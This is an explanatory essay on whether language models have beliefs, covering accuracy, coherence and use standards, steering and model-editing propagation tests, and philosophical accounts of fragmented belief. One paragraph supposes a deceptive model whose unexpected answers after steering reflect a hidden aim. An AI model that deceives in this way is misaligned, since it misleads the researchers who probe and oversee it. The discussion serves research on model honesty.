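Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for representations inside a language model. Accuracy requires a representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and to work for combinations of sentences as well as single ones. Uniformity requires that researchers can read it the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on it, as one relies on a belief, when producing output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

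A propagation test can provide evidence about coherence that a test of an unaltered model can't. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked several unaltered models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answered yes to the first two questions had to answer yes to the third to count as coherent. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent model.

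Accuracy and coherence should go together in such a test, because true statements never contradict one another. A model that had memorized every answer separately would look perfectly coherent as long as the answers were true. If we steer the model towards a falsehood, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, its memorized answers about the tower's country and river no longer fit, and it can stay coherent only by changing some of them.

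A propagation test can show whether the model uses the changed state for anything other than reporting it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to choose. A changed answer about whether umbrellas keep people dry would not be enough to show this.

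It is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because the belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, though the two would give different answers. So when a model gives an unexpected answer after steering, its belief may have changed, but it may be pursuing an unexpected aim.

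Propagation provides less evidence about the other two standards, accuracy and uniformity. Researchers have to measure accuracy in the unsteered model, since the steered proposition is usually false on purpose. Testing uniformity would require checking whether the same kind of vector works across many subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Proving that a model has separate records would therefore not prove that it has no beliefs.

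### Fragmented belief

Some philosophers think that human beliefs are themselves piecemeal. The best-known example comes from David Lewis's 1982 paper "Logic for Equivocators", and Egan (2021) retells it in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Lewis once held three beliefs that can't all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

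Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. On the street, Lewis points north as if the street ran east–west, and on the train he points north along the tracks. He never acts as if he thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. Egan therefore gives the fragmented account of belief, in which Lewis has two internally consistent maps and uses them in different situations.

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes such a mind with an access table, which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. In their example, Jack hears the name Beatrice Ogden and immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H. But when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. The Eiffel Tower edit had a similar result, with the model getting from the tower to Rome but hardly at all from Rome to the tower. An access table for the steered model might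 look like this.

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| A question about which city the tower is in | The tower is in Rome |
| A question about the river in the tower's city | The tower is in Paris |
| A request for a list of Rome's landmarks | Nothing about the tower |

On this account, incomplete spread means the new belief is available for some purposes and not for others. Versions of the account differ on whether that is enough to say the model believes the tower is in Rome. According to Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*, a person believes something if at least one of their belief states entails it. The first row would then be enough, and the second row would mean the model also believes the tower is in Paris. Elga and Rayo reject such a simple rule and would attribute the belief only if the table predicts enough of the behavior people ordinarily expect from someone who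 holds it. A model that changes only its answer to the direct question would probably fall short.

Fragmentation is compatible with both separate records and records that go unread. Lewis wrote that the cause might lie in "the way it is stored" or "the way it is used", and Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism open. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats the division of beliefs into several states as one explanation of limited access and the processing of representations as another.

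Fragmentation may even be useful. Elga and Rayo mention Egan's 2008 suggestion that creatures like us may need it, because our senses give us beliefs immediately but are not always reliable. If a mistaken perception immediately changed every belief that depends on it, one error could do a lot of damage. The same might be true of a language model given a lot of false text, though nobody has shown that partial propagation protects models from such damage.

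The usual objection is that fragmentation can accommodate almost any pattern of behavior. If a model answers "Rome" to one question and "Paris" to the next, one can always assign the answers to different fragments. Egan accepts that an account with no limit on such divisions would only redescribe the behavior. Norby makes a more basic objection in *Against fragmentation*, and argues that calling a fragment active just means that its beliefs are guiding behavior. The claim that people act on a belief when its fragment is active would then be true by definition.

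Norby also argues that the account can't distinguish belief from going along with something. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass and talk as if it were, just as you would if you had a fragment containing that belief. Steered models raise the same difficulty, because a model that is only supposing that the tower is in Rome could give many of the expected answers.

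Elga and Rayo answer the worry about triviality by requiring the situations in a table to be broad enough to describe behavior systematically. For models, researchers could make this requirement stricter by choosing the rows in advance. They could build a table from steering results on 50 landmarks and use it to predict the results on another 50. If a three-row table predicted those results no better than the overall propagation rate, the rows would explain nothing.

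Requiring each fragment to be consistent would also rule out some patterns. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a mind as a family of probability functions, one for each kind of choice. A steered model should therefore still pass the negation check within one kind of choice. If it affirmed both a claim and its negation in the same question format, a coherent fragment would poorly describe its answers in that format.

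### Moved to Rome or built there?

To judge whether a steered belief has propagated, a researcher must know what should follow from it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that researchers often don't know this. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese back to Earth and called it rock. Lewis proposed judging such cases by the possible world most similar to our own, but people can't always say which world that is.

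The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome raises the same difficulty, because the tower could have been built there or moved there from Paris. The Tiber runs through the tower's city in both cases. But if a question asks which city had the world's tallest structure in 1900, the answer is Rome only if the tower was already there. If it moved in 1950, the answer is still Paris, and a test that expects "Rome" will mark a sensible answer as a failure.

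A model could also remain consistent by keeping the tower in France and placing Rome there too. This would be absurd, but the researcher can easily check for it by asking the model which country Rome is in.

One way around the problem is to test only consequences that a definition or a rule settles, as Othello, the hidden-bit task and the question about the vans do. For ordinary facts, the safest consequences to test are contradictions, since a tower in Rome is not also in Paris, however it got there. This restriction makes scoring reliable but leaves out most of what people would want a changed belief to affect, including the language that the guards probably speak.

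Another solution is to state the probabilities. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* does this in its invented world, where a new place of education can change a person's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The benchmark also specifies how much evidence an edit represents, because weak evidence should change less than strong evidence. It calculates the probability that someone studied at university o as

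p(o) = (1 + n_o) / (K + N)

Here n_o is the number of sentences that name university o, K is the number of possible universities, and N is the total number of sentences about where the person studied. If there are 20 possible universities and the training text contains ten sentences that all name the old one, the edit would have to count as 550 sentences naming the new university to give it a probability of 0.95. The benchmark gives each edit either a weight of 1,000 sentences or the smallest weight that brings the new answer's probability to at least 0.95. The drawback is that researchers have to train a model from scratch on the invented world. The paper's model had 83 million parameters, and the paper acknowledges that a larger one might do better.

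Researchers can also compare the steered model's inferences with those the same model makes without steering when the prompt states the proposition. If the prompted model assumes that someone moved the tower, the same assumption from the steered model is scored as correct. This fits the paper's point that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs, which differ between models. But the prompted model may only be supposing that the proposition is true, and it may also miss consequences, as GPT-3 often did in RippleEdits.

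A simpler check is to ask the steered model how the tower came to be in Rome and compare its other answers with that account. The model may answer that Eiffel's company built the tower there or that someone moved it later, but its answers are inconsistent if those to the question about 1900 and a question about the Paris fair of 1889 are based on different histories.

### People miss consequences too

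Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television. The friend went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer and realized the mistake only when the computer didn't start. The friend clearly had beliefs about electricity, but didn't apply them when deciding to use the computer. Elga and Rayo give another example, asking whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people can't answer at once, although they know how to spell "dreamt". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly describes overlooking that a chess move allows an easy checkmate as a problem of access, not ignorance. Schwarz finds fragmentation a promising explanation of such cases but calls it "a crude simplification".

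Stich's criterion allows for partial propagation, since Stich accepts that people don't draw every inference logic permits and that some inferences may be psychologically impossible for them. It therefore doesn't settle whether a system has beliefs. A state that combined with nothing else would fail the criterion, but one that propagates to only a third of its consequences might pass if those consequences were varied enough.

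*Are language models rational?* contrasts a person with contradictory beliefs, who breaks the norms of rationality, with a toaster, to which those norms don't apply. It argues that a model trained only to predict text is more like the toaster, because its task is to match text that contains many contradictions. Further training for truthfulness may give a model beliefs and make the norms apply to it. Many of the ripple tests used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had no such training. On this view, their incoherence may not be a failure of rationality, while the same pattern in a model trained to be truthful could be an ordinary failure to work out what its beliefs imply.
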